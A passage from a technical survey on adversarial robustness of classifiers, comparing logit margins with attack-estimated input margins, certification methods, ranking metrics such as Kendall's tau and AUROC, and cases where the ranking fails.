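The estimate also takes more computation than the logit margin. Computing the gradient of the gap to the runner-up takes a backward pass, and covering every rival class requires a gradient for each one. On a ten-class problem, this is still far less computation than a full attack. With a thousand classes, a tester would normally check only the highest-scoring rivals and accept the risk of missing a lower-scoring class whose decision boundary is closer.

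### Large margins in steep regions

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a large logit margin and a low loss at an input do not limit how quickly the classifier's output can change nearby. For any positive numbers τ, ε′ and C, there are a classifier and an input with a margin above τ, a loss below ε′ and a local Lipschitz constant above C. Their method, AGAT, saves time in adversarial training by attacking only some of the images in each batch. Earlier methods chose which images to attack using scores such as loss or logit margin, which depend only on the network's output at the image itself.

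The proof builds a two-class linear classifier. Choose a point x₀ and a direction u of length 1, and let

f₁(z) = A − n(z − x₀) · u and f₂(z) = 0.

At x₀ the margin is A, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−A)), which approaches zero as A grows. Moving along u lowers f₁ by n per unit of distance, so the local Lipschitz constant is n. A and n can be chosen independently, so both can be as large as desired.

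Asante and colleagues take this to show that an input can look safe and still lie in an unstable region. The region is unstable in the sense that the logits change quickly there, but this does not mean that a different class is near. The boundary in this example is A/n from x₀. With A = 10 and n = 1,000 it is 0.01 away, and with A = 1,000,000 and the same n it is 1,000 away. Both versions have a large margin and a large constant, but only the first is fragile at any realistic limit. A high constant can even be irrelevant to the boundary, because two logits can rise and fall steeply together while the gap between them stays the same.

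The construction supports a stronger statement than the theorem, namely that a logit margin alone sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the input margin. For any logit margin A and any perturbation limit ε, choosing n greater than A/ε puts the boundary within ε of the input. Choosing a small enough n puts the boundary as far away as desired, even when A is tiny.

The classifier in the example is linear, with slope n at every input, so every logit margin is exactly n times the distance to the boundary and sorting by margin puts the inputs in the correct order. The ranking can be wrong only if the slope differs between inputs of the same network, as it does for A and B in the table. The theorem doesn't cover how often that happens in trained networks. Asante and colleagues also compare their selection method with margin-based selection in training, but they measure the robustness of the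 trained networks, not the accuracy of a ranking.

### Networks built with a constant of 1

The logit margin yields a useful certificate when the network's design fixes the Lipschitz constant. The most common approach gives every layer a constant of at most 1, so their product, which bounds the constant of the whole network, is also at most 1. A linear layer meets this condition if its weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves the length of every change, and ReLU already meets it. A single forward pass then certifies an ℓ2 distance of m/√2, where m is the margin. To certify an image at 36/255, the smallest limit in common use for these networks, the margin must exceed 0.20, and at 108/255 it must exceed 0.60.

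Brau and colleagues note that even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a network trained without regard to its margins may produce certificates that are correct but close to zero. Training therefore includes a penalty for margins below a target such as √2 · ε. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up its logits without moving the boundary, but a network with a fixed constant has to move the boundary away from the training images.

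*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this type of network to two billion parameters. It computes a certified distance for each rival and keeps the smallest. The table compares its best CIFAR models with BRO, a design from 2025. All four models were trained on additional synthetic images. The last three columns give the percentage of test images classified correctly and certified at each ℓ2 limit.

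| Test set | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRO | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

The LipNeXt models have 512 million parameters and the BRO models 68 million, so most of the gains at the larger limits are small relative to the increase in size. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 41.2 per cent of images at a limit of 36/255. A version trained for a limit of 1 certifies 22.4 per cent at that limit, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 41.0 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for the first version.

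These percentages are lower bounds on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, LipNeXt classifies about 37 per cent of the images correctly without certifying them. Some of these images have counterexamples within that radius, and others are robust but have certificates too weak to show it. These are the images worth attacking, because the other correctly classified images are certified to have no counterexamples within the radius. Ranking the uncertified images by margin gives only a guess at their ranking by distance, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits how steep the gap can be but allows it to be flat.

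Signed distance classifiers also remove the flat regions. Brau and colleagues describe the two-class case, where a single score F = f₁ − f₂ is zero on the boundary. If F is smooth and its gradient has a norm of exactly 1 throughout a region around the boundary, then the absolute value of F equals the distance to the boundary for inputs near it. Sorting those inputs by margin is therefore the same as sorting them by distance.

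All such certificates depend on a correct value of L. Some programs estimate a layer's constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified distance. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors of this general kind in the reference code for GloRo, a published certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test set at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, but an attack found more counterexamples within that distance than the figure allows.

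### Certificates from noisy votes

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate from a network of any design. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and outputs the class with the most votes. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class and p_B the probability that it gets the second. The smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

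R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that this formula, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues, also divides a gap by its maximum slope. Adding noise averages the network's decisions over a neighbourhood, and a small shift of the input moves that neighbourhood only slightly, so each Φ⁻¹(p_k) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of movement, whatever the original network. The gap between two of them changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R.

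This formula uses the gap between transformed vote shares, not the original network's logit margin. An image with a large logit margin can have a small R if noise often changes its predicted class. The plain difference in vote shares cannot replace R either. With σ = 0.5, vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 0.8 and give a radius of 0.64, while shares of 0.8 and 0.001 differ by slightly less and give 0.98. R is only a lower bound on the distance, so ranking inputs by R can also put them in the wrong order.

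In practice p_A and p_B are unknown, so the program estimates them from a finite number of votes. To keep the certificate valid with high probability, it uses a lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B, which caps the radius for a given number of votes. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the lower limit for p_A at 99.9 per cent confidence is only 0.993. With an upper limit of 0.007 for p_B, the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.23. Every image with a unanimous vote gets this radius, so distinguishing between them by radius requires more samples.

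## Testing whether the margin ranks inputs by fragility

The ratio of logit margin to distance can vary between inputs, so a tester has to measure how well the two agree on the network in question. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that need ranking.
2. Run the network on each input and record its logit margin.
3. Run a minimum-perturbation attack on each input and record the size of the smallest change it finds that alters the predicted class. This size is the estimated input margin.
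4. Compare the two lists of margins.

A minimum-perturbation attack, such as DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, with no limit on the size of that change. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), the AutoAttack component that minimizes the perturbation. An attack with a fixed limit, such as PGD, shows only whether it broke each input at that limit. This is enough for two of the three measures below, but Kendall's τ requires distances.

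The sample should resemble the queue the tester plans to sort. If the queue will contain only correctly classified inputs, the sample should too. Ngnawé and colleagues included misclassified images, so their figures may not hold exactly for a queue without them.

A few hundred inputs are usually enough to estimate τ, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that their estimates varied little with sample size. For 500 inputs and a true τ of 0.75, the standard error is at most about 0.04. The false positive rate is noisier because it depends on the few fragile inputs with the largest logit margins. If 250 of the 500 inputs are fragile, the threshold depends on about a dozen of them.

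### Three measures of agreement

**Kendall's τ** compares the two rankings over every pair of inputs. A pair is concordant if the input with the larger logit margin also has the larger input margin, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.75 means the logit margin puts 87.5 per cent of input pairs in the right order.

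**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking at a single perturbation limit. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile input has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

To catch nearly all the fragile inputs, the tester sets a threshold on the logit margin so that 95% of them fall at or below it. The **false positive rate at 95% recall** is the share of robust inputs that also fall at or below that threshold and so are wrongly flagged as fragile.

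Suppose five inputs have these margins:

| Input | Logit margin | Input margin (in 1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 |
| C | 1.4 | 4 |
| D | 2.2 | 11 |
| E | 3.0 | 9 |

Of the ten pairs, only B–C and D–E are discordant, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, A, B and C are fragile and D and E are robust. Any threshold between 1.4 and 2.2 separates the two groups perfectly, despite the imperfect τ. Other limits give different results:

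| Perturbation limit | Fragile inputs | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | A, C | 0.83 | 33% |
| 8/255 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10/255 | A, B, C, E | 0.75 | 100% |

There are so few fragile inputs that flagging 95 per cent of them means flagging them all. At 10/255, flagging E requires a threshold of at least 3.0, which also flags D, the only robust input.

A discordant pair causes an error only when the perturbation limit lies between its two input margins. B and C, for example, are in the wrong order, but this matters only for limits from 4/255 up to 5/255. Kendall's τ therefore summarises the ranking over all limits, while the AUROC and the false positive rate describe it at one limit. Those two measures are more useful than τ to a tester with a fixed limit. For a tester who hasn't chosen a limit, or plans to use several, τ is also worth checking.

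### When a threshold exists for every limit

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins put all inputs in the same order. Let m(x) be the logit margin of x and d(x) its input margin. Formally, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) if and only if m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to separate fragile from robust inputs perfectly at every perturbation limit. An input is fragile at limit ε if d(x) ≤ ε, and robust otherwise. A threshold λ on the logit margin m(x) separates a finite set of inputs perfectly if every fragile input has m(x) ≤ λ and every robust input has m(x) > λ.

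To prove that consistency is sufficient, take any finite set and any limit ε:

1. Let λ be the largest logit margin among the fragile inputs. Every fragile input then has a logit margin of at most λ.
2. Each robust input has a larger input margin than every fragile input.
3. By consistency, it also has a larger logit margin than every fragile input, so its logit margin exceeds λ.

If the set contains no fragile inputs, any threshold below the smallest logit margin works.

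To prove that consistency is necessary, suppose that the network puts two inputs, a and b, in the wrong order:

1. The input margin of a is smaller than that of b, but the logit margin of a is at least as large as that of b.
2. Set ε equal to the input margin of a. At this limit, a is fragile and b is robust.
3. A threshold that catches a must be at least m(a), so it is also at least m(b) and wrongly flags b. No threshold separates the two.

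The second half of the proof does not cover inputs with equal input margins. The formal definition requires such inputs to have equal logit margins too, but perfect separation doesn't. Two inputs that are both 5/255 from the boundary are either both fragile or both robust at any limit, so separation can still be perfect if their logit margins are 1 and 2. The theorem is correct if the definition applies only to pairs with different input margins. This restriction matters little in practice because estimated distances are rarely exactly equal.

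The theorem concerns perfect rankings, and no deep network in the study has one. For example, it does not give the error rate for a network with a τ of 0.75, because that rate depends on where the discordant pairs lie relative to the perturbation limit.

### Evidence from 2017 and 2021

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues had already connected the gap between the top two logits to the success of small attacks. They mainly studied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in the direction that increases the loss.

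Their argument uses the same linear approximation as the gradient-normalised margin, but divides the gap to each rival class by the rate at which this attack closes it. The smallest ratio predicts the perturbation size at which the attack succeeds. On the MNIST test set, this prediction was close to the actual size for inputs that needed only a small perturbation, and less accurate for the others.

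They then simplified the formula in two ways. They kept only the runner-up class, because its gap closed first in more than 95 per cent of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They also replaced the runner-up's closing rate with its average c̄ over the whole data set, which gives

predicted size ≈ (logit margin of x) / c̄.

Since c̄ is the same for every input, this formula ranks inputs by logit margin alone. Cubuk and colleagues report that on MNIST its predictions remained strongly correlated with the actual sizes.

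The formula also predicts how many inputs an attack of size ε will break, which is the number with a logit margin of at most c̄ · ε. If logit margins near zero are all about equally common, doubling a small ε should double the number of broken inputs. For ImageNet networks and ε below 0.2 on the same pixel scale, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to ε raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.1, where a power of 1 means the drop is proportional to ε. This held even for adversarially trained networks.

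Such totals are weak evidence for a ranking, because they would be the same if the attack had succeeded on an equal number of different inputs. The MNIST comparison is stronger because it matches predictions to individual inputs. However, it measures distance along a single gradient direction, and that distance can be longer than the input margin.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at much larger perturbation limits, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks classified 94.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The adversarially trained networks classified 74.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 41.5 per cent under attack. In these networks, images with large logit margins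 were much more likely to survive the attack.

The ordinary networks had larger logit margins on average, although they had no robustness. Someone comparing average margins would therefore have picked the wrong network as the more robust.

A ranking from one network may also be wrong for another. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the length of the list. These made up 11.8 per cent of images on average when one network was trained ordinarily and the other adversarially, compared with about 1.1 per cent when both were trained adversarially and differed only in their random starting point. A tester should therefore compute new margins after adversarial training, even if the architecture and data are unchanged.

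### Results on 47 robustly trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of logit margins with estimated input margins. They tested 32 networks under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They took most of these from RobustBench and trained five ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 themselves, using different forms of adversarial training. The networks included three transformers and convolutional networks of several sizes. For each network, they ran the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images. They also tested ten CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ2 norm and used 1,000 images to test five ImageNet networks.

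The table leaves out two CIFAR-10 networks with much weaker agreement (τ of 0.28 and 0.43). For these, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to produce a better score.

| Networks | Perturbation limit | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 for CIFAR-10 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
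| 10 for CIFAR-10 | 0.5, ℓ2 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| 5 for ImageNet | 4/255, ℓ∞ | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

These results support the fragility claim for most robustly trained image classifiers. They also show how much time a tester can save. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 inputs are fragile, and the false positive rate is 20 per cent when 95 per cent of the fragile inputs are caught. The tester then checks 3,800 fragile inputs and 1,200 robust ones, or half of the total. In a random order, finding as many fragile inputs would take about 9,500 checks.

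The false positive rate can differ widely between networks with the same τ. Two CIFAR-10 networks with a τ of 0.74 under the ℓ∞ norm had false positive rates of 17.6 and 30.9 per cent. A network trained for the ℓ2 norm had the same τ and a rate of 8.0 per cent. A tester therefore can't tell from τ alone how many robust inputs a threshold will flag.

Ngnawé and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97 to 0.99 on CIFAR-100, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are fragile. They give 0.5 as the score of a random ranking, but the correct baseline is the share of all inputs that are fragile. A high score is less impressive when most inputs are fragile, and comparisons between networks can mislead when that share differs.

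Researchers varied the perturbation limit for one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 network and found that the logit margin remained a good detector of fragile images. They considered the balance between fragile and robust images too uneven for a useful test at limits below 2/255 or above 16/255.

In a CIFAR-10 network with a high overall τ, agreement was also strong within each class. A high overall τ doesn't guarantee this. If cats tend to have small margins of both kinds and lorries large ones, τ will be high over the two classes together even if the logit margin doesn't separate fragile cats from robust ones.

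### Robust accuracy is not a substitute for the test

A more robust network does not necessarily have a more reliable ranking. Ngnawé and colleagues found that τ did not depend on robust accuracy:

| Test set | Robust accuracy | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.0% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 0.83 |

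Robust accuracy depends on how many inputs are far enough from the boundary, whereas τ depends on whether the logit margin puts them in the right order. A network can do well on one and badly on the other, so its leaderboard rank doesn't show whether its margins are useful. Ngnawé and colleagues stress that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't imply margin consistency either.

### Errors in the estimated distances

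Like DeepFool, FAB finds only upper bounds on the input margin. The test therefore compares the logit margin with the distance an attack finds, which may be larger than the true distance.

Ngnawé and colleagues checked the estimates against AutoAttack. For each network, they compared the robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of test images that were correctly classified and had an estimated input margin above 8/255. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that FAB rarely placed an image on the wrong side of 8/255. But AutoAttack can also miss counterexamples, and agreement at 8/255 is weak evidence that distances far above or below it are accurate.

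Errors in the estimated distances can raise or lower τ. Errors unrelated to the logit margin scramble the order of the distances and usually lower τ. If the attack works less well on inputs with large logit margins, it will overestimate their distances more than the others, and τ will be too high. This could happen on a network whose gradients are of little use to the attack when the top logit is far above the rest.

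A tester can reduce the problem by running a second minimum-perturbation attack and keeping the smaller distance for each input. If τ changes noticeably, the first set of estimates was not good enough. On small networks, a complete verifier can check some of the distances by proving that no counterexample exists within a slightly smaller distance. The test isn't possible if the attacks can't break enough inputs, and Ngnawé and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach.

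### Why the two margins might agree

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one behave locally like an isometry (a map that preserves distances), up to a constant scaling factor κ. They require this only in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. A ResNet-18 can't preserve distances in every direction, because it reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image to 512 features.

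Let h(x) be the features of an input x, and let x′ be the nearest point to x on the decision boundary. The argument is as follows:

1. The distance from x to x′ is κ times the distance from h(x) to h(x′).
2. The features h(x′) are the nearest point to h(x) on the boundary in feature space, so the input margin is κ times the feature margin.
3. If the weight vectors of the last layer are about equally far apart, the feature margin is proportional to the logit margin.
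4. The input margin is therefore proportional to the logit margin, and both rank the inputs in the same way.

The argument works only if κ is about the same for every input. Even if the network preserves distances around each input, the ranking can be wrong if κ varies between inputs.

To test the idea, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance in feature space between each image and the adversarial example that FAB found for it. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because two quantities can correlate without being proportional. The second step also requires that the nearest boundary point in input space becomes the nearest one in feature space, and the correlation doesn't show this.

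### Later work and other kinds of data

Two papers from 2026 treat a small logit margin as a sign of fragility, but neither repeats the comparison with attack-estimated distances. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tumours. It reports a Kendall's τ between the logit margin and the feature margin of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Both margins come from the same logits, so the high values don't show that slides with small logit margins are easier to attack.

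Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weaknesses that average robust accuracy can hide. They use a reference network to give each training image the score

s(x) = m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁,

where m is the true-class margin. The score is a first-order estimate of the smallest gap that an ℓ∞ change of size ε can produce. It is negative exactly when the gradient-normalised margin is below ε, so both scores predict the same inputs to be fragile. They can still rank the inputs differently. With a small ε, the order is close to that of the logit margin, and with a large ε the slope dominates.

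Jung and Szyller select the lowest-scoring images, change their labels to the runner-up class and train a new network on the altered data. They then attack the images whose new labels the network has learned, trying to restore the original class. When they relabelled 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack succeeded on 91.1 per cent of the images it targeted, compared with 36.8 per cent for a conventional attack on ordinary images. This difference combines the effect of choosing low-scoring images with that of giving them wrong labels, so it doesn't measure how often low-scoring images with correct labels are fragile.

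For text, the evidence is less favourable. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested four word-replacement attacks on four language models, using two-class film reviews and six-class tweets. They measured how far each attack had to move a text, for example by the distance between numerical representations of its meaning. Model confidence was not enough to identify the easiest and hardest texts to attack, and a small network trained for the purpose did much better. For the two-class reviews, ranking by confidence is the same as ranking by logit margin, so the result applies directly to the heuristic. However, these models had ordinary training, whereas the strong results for images come from robustly trained networks.

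Raina and Gales also found little overlap between the texts that were easiest to break under different attacks. Attacks differ in which word changes they allow and how they measure distance, so a text can be close to the boundary under one attack and far from it under another. A tester working with text therefore has to repeat the comparison for each attack of interest.

This test needs an attack rather than random noise, because an image can keep its class under heavy noise and still have a counterexample very close by. If the logit gap changes linearly with the input, a random change to a CIFAR image typically has to be about 55 times as long in ℓ2 as the smallest change that closes the gap. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) considers whether changes such as Gaussian noise flip a network's prediction, which is a different kind of fragility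 from having a counterexample nearby.

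## Where the ranking fails and which scores can replace it

If the logit margin ranks a sample of inputs badly, the cause determines whether to change the perturbation limit, use a stronger attack, or replace the margin with another score.

### Networks without adversarial training

A network trained only on unaltered images may have almost no robust inputs for the margin to pick out. Asante and colleagues tested such networks with a 50-step PGD attack. The networks correctly classified 0.29 per cent of the MNIST test images (perturbation limit 0.3) and none of those from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet-200 (limit 8/255).

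If 9,900 of 10,000 inputs are fragile, finding them all takes 9,900 checks even with a perfect ranking. A sign of this problem is that an attack breaks nearly every input in the sample. The AUROC is then unreliable or undefined, because the sample contains few or no robust inputs.

If the robustness question allows a lower perturbation limit, using one can restore the balance between images that have counterexamples and images that don't. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues examined, most of the correctly classified training images were within 4/255 of the decision boundary. A limit of 1/255 or 2/255 might divide the images more evenly, but the results would apply only at that limit.

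### Training that moves the boundary directly

Two of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested ranked images poorly at 8/255 (τ of 0.28 and 0.43, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.83), although each had plenty of fragile and robust images. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the input margin itself.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced max-margin adversarial training, the method used to train the first network. Ngnawé and colleagues credit this network to a different paper in their main results table, but to Ding and colleagues in their text. The network's accuracy on unaltered images, 84.36 per cent, also matches that of a network in *MMA Training*.

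Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit for every training image. MMA training adapts to each image:

1. If the network classifies the image correctly, an attack estimates the nearest point at which the class changes. It runs PGD, then searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the logits tie.
2. If that point is closer than a cap (32/255 for this network), training lowers the loss there, which pushes the boundary away from the image.
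3. If the network misclassifies the image, training lowers the ordinary loss at the image itself.

These terms make up two-thirds of the total loss, and the ordinary loss on all unaltered images makes up the rest. Ding and colleagues added the ordinary loss because, without it, the loss was so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

MMA training could plausibly weaken the link between logit margin and distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network gives two images a logit margin of 5 each, and the margin falls steadily to zero at 2/255 from the first image and 20/255 from the second. Standard adversarial training at 8/255 would give the first image a loss of about 15 and the second a loss of about 0.05, so it would push strongly to flatten the slope around the first. MMA training measures the loss at each image's own boundary point, where the two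 logits are equal and the loss is always 0.69. The ordinary loss on the unperturbed images is also the same for both, because it depends only on the logit margin. MMA training pushes both boundaries outwards, but its loss doesn't penalise the tenfold difference in slope.

The second network uses DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues. Its accuracies match those of a DyART network trained with additional generated images. DyART estimates each image's distance R to a smoothed version of the boundary and adds a cost to the ordinary loss:

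h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R is below a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

The positive constant α controls how strongly training favours images with small distances. The penalty depends only on the distance, so again only the ordinary loss acts on the logit margin at the image itself.

Other results count against a simple version of this explanation. A network trained for the ℓ2 norm, apparently also with MMA, had the lowest τ of the ten ℓ2 networks, 0.66, but its AUROC was 0.96 and its ranking was still useful. The ordinary loss can't be the whole cause either, because two networks trained with TRADES, which also combines an accuracy term with a robustness term, had a τ of 0.74 and 0.75. A method designed to reduce excessive input margins produced one of the two highest τ values on CIFAR-100, 0.85. A tester can investigate a weak network by dividing each logit margin by the estimated distance and checking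 how widely the ratio varies.

This failure shows up as a low τ or AUROC on a sample with a reasonable mix of fragile and robust inputs. In a weakly consistent network, τ also varied considerably between classes. Accuracy figures do not reveal the failure, since the DyART network had the highest accuracy of the 19 networks on unaltered images and the third-highest robust accuracy.

In both networks, a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the fragile images also flagged about 83 per cent of the robust ones. If 4,000 of 10,000 images are fragile, the tester would need about 8,800 checks to find 95 per cent of them, compared with 9,500 in a random order. The DyART network's higher AUROC therefore helps little when the tester wants nearly all the fragile images, though it may still help when the tester can check only the start of the queue.

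### Inflated logits and masked gradients

Defensive distillation, an older defence, trains a network on another network's probabilities. During training, it divides the logits by a large constant, such as 100, before applying softmax. It drops the division after training, which leaves the network with very large logits. This rescaling doesn't affect the ranking, but large logits can disable the attack a tester uses to check the ranking.

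Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of a smoothed logit gap multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so a small multiplier does no harm by itself. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the multiplier becomes exactly zero once the logit margin exceeds about 105, and often much sooner if the program computes it by subtracting p from 1. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it fails on the inputs with the largest margins, which makes the ranking look better than it is.

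This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to lead an attack to counterexamples that exist. One symptom is a gradient of zero at many inputs. Another is that an attack on the logit gap, or one without gradients, finds counterexamples where PGD found none. If large logits are the only problem, dividing them by a constant before computing the loss restores the gradient without changing any prediction.

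A check on a small sample can fail to reveal that an attack is weak. Ding and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images for each of their ℓ∞ networks, and it found no adversarial example for any image that had survived the gradient-based attacks. Their PGD attacks put the robust accuracy of the MMA network at 47.18 per cent, but AutoAttack gave 41.44 per cent for what appears to be the same network.

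Training that acts on the logits doesn't necessarily spoil the ranking. Logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of paired inputs, such as an image and its adversarial version. Ngnawé and colleagues trained two networks with variants of this method and found τ values of 0.72 and 0.77. Both networks had a robust accuracy of about 40 per cent, so these results don't show how the margin behaves when apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

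### Collapsed features

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that very long training might also weaken the ranking. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, neural collapse can occur. The features of each class gather around their mean, and the class means become equally far apart, as do the weight vectors of the last layer.

In a complete collapse, every training image of a class would have the same features and therefore the same logit margin, whether it was 2/255 or 20/255 from the boundary. Real networks don't collapse completely, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the features' remaining differences from the class mean carry the information about distance.

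This is a conjecture, because τ was not measured while a network collapsed. The symptom would be nearly identical logit margins within each predicted class. A tester who saved copies of a network during training could calculate τ for each copy and use an earlier one if agreement falls. Test images may remain more spread out than training images, so the comparison should use the kind of input that the tester plans to rank.

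### Unfamiliar inputs and hidden counterexamples

The strong results for robustly trained networks come from standard test sets, which resemble the training data. Ngnawé and colleagues leave inputs from other sources, and inputs designed to mislead the ranking, to future work. A tester who receives images from a new camera should retest the ranking on a sample of those images.

The adversarial images that Ngnawé and colleagues generated had very small logit margins because their attack searched for the nearest boundary point. An attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size can continue past the boundary and produce a confident wrong answer. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that, for 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at 2/255, using low maximum probability to distinguish attacked images from unaltered ones gave an AUROC of 0.37.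 Because this is below 0.5, the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the unaltered ones.

A network can also contain counterexamples that strong attacks miss. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such networks to find errors in verifiers. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each. For half of the inputs, they chose a counterexample near the edge of the ball around the input. They then trained each network to misclassify the chosen points, using PGD to make it robust elsewhere in the balls. They kept only the counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a 5,000-step PGD attack with 1,000 random starts could find, which left 206 across 26 networks.

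The training method that plants counterexamples sets a target logit lead of 0.01 for the wrong class at the planted points. It doesn't require small margins at the original inputs, and its robustness objective tends to widen them, so a large margin at one of these inputs is no evidence against a planted counterexample. The usual test of the ranking also misses the problem, because the attack finds no fragile inputs to compare with the others.

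Proofs are the natural remedy, but the benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly reported inputs with planted counterexamples as verified on two networks with average-pooling layers. The 2023 version of Marabou made the same kind of error on a network with tanh units and on two transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share the software that computes their bounds, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independently built tools. These networks show that hidden counterexamples are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

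### Scores that use more information

A tester can compare several alternative scores on the sample that has already been attacked, without running more full attacks. The table lists the work each score needs after the forward pass that gives the logits.

| Score | Work done once | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-normalised margin, runner-up only | None | One backward pass |
| Gradient-normalised margin, ten classes | None | Up to nine backward passes |
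| Score from ten PGD steps | None | About ten forward and backward passes |
| Learned pseudo-margin | 5,000 attacks and training a small network | One pass through the small network |
| Augmentation-based stability score | None | One forward pass on an altered copy |

The gradient-normalised margin is the obvious first choice when slopes differ between inputs. However, Ding and colleagues warn that methods relying on local information often estimate the input margin inaccurately. Their flat loss curves show how this can happen, since a small gradient at the image can make a nearby boundary look distant. Ngnawé and colleagues did not try the gradient-normalised margin on their two weak networks, so it isn't clear whether it would have fixed the ranking.

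A few attack steps explore more of the ball. An early score based on them was the number of steps needed to change the class, which the training method GAIRAT used to give more weight to vulnerable images. This count is crude because a ten-step attack can produce only a few different values, and it depends on the step size and the path taken. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaced the count with differences between class probabilities, which vary continuously. The loss after a few steps is another continuous score.

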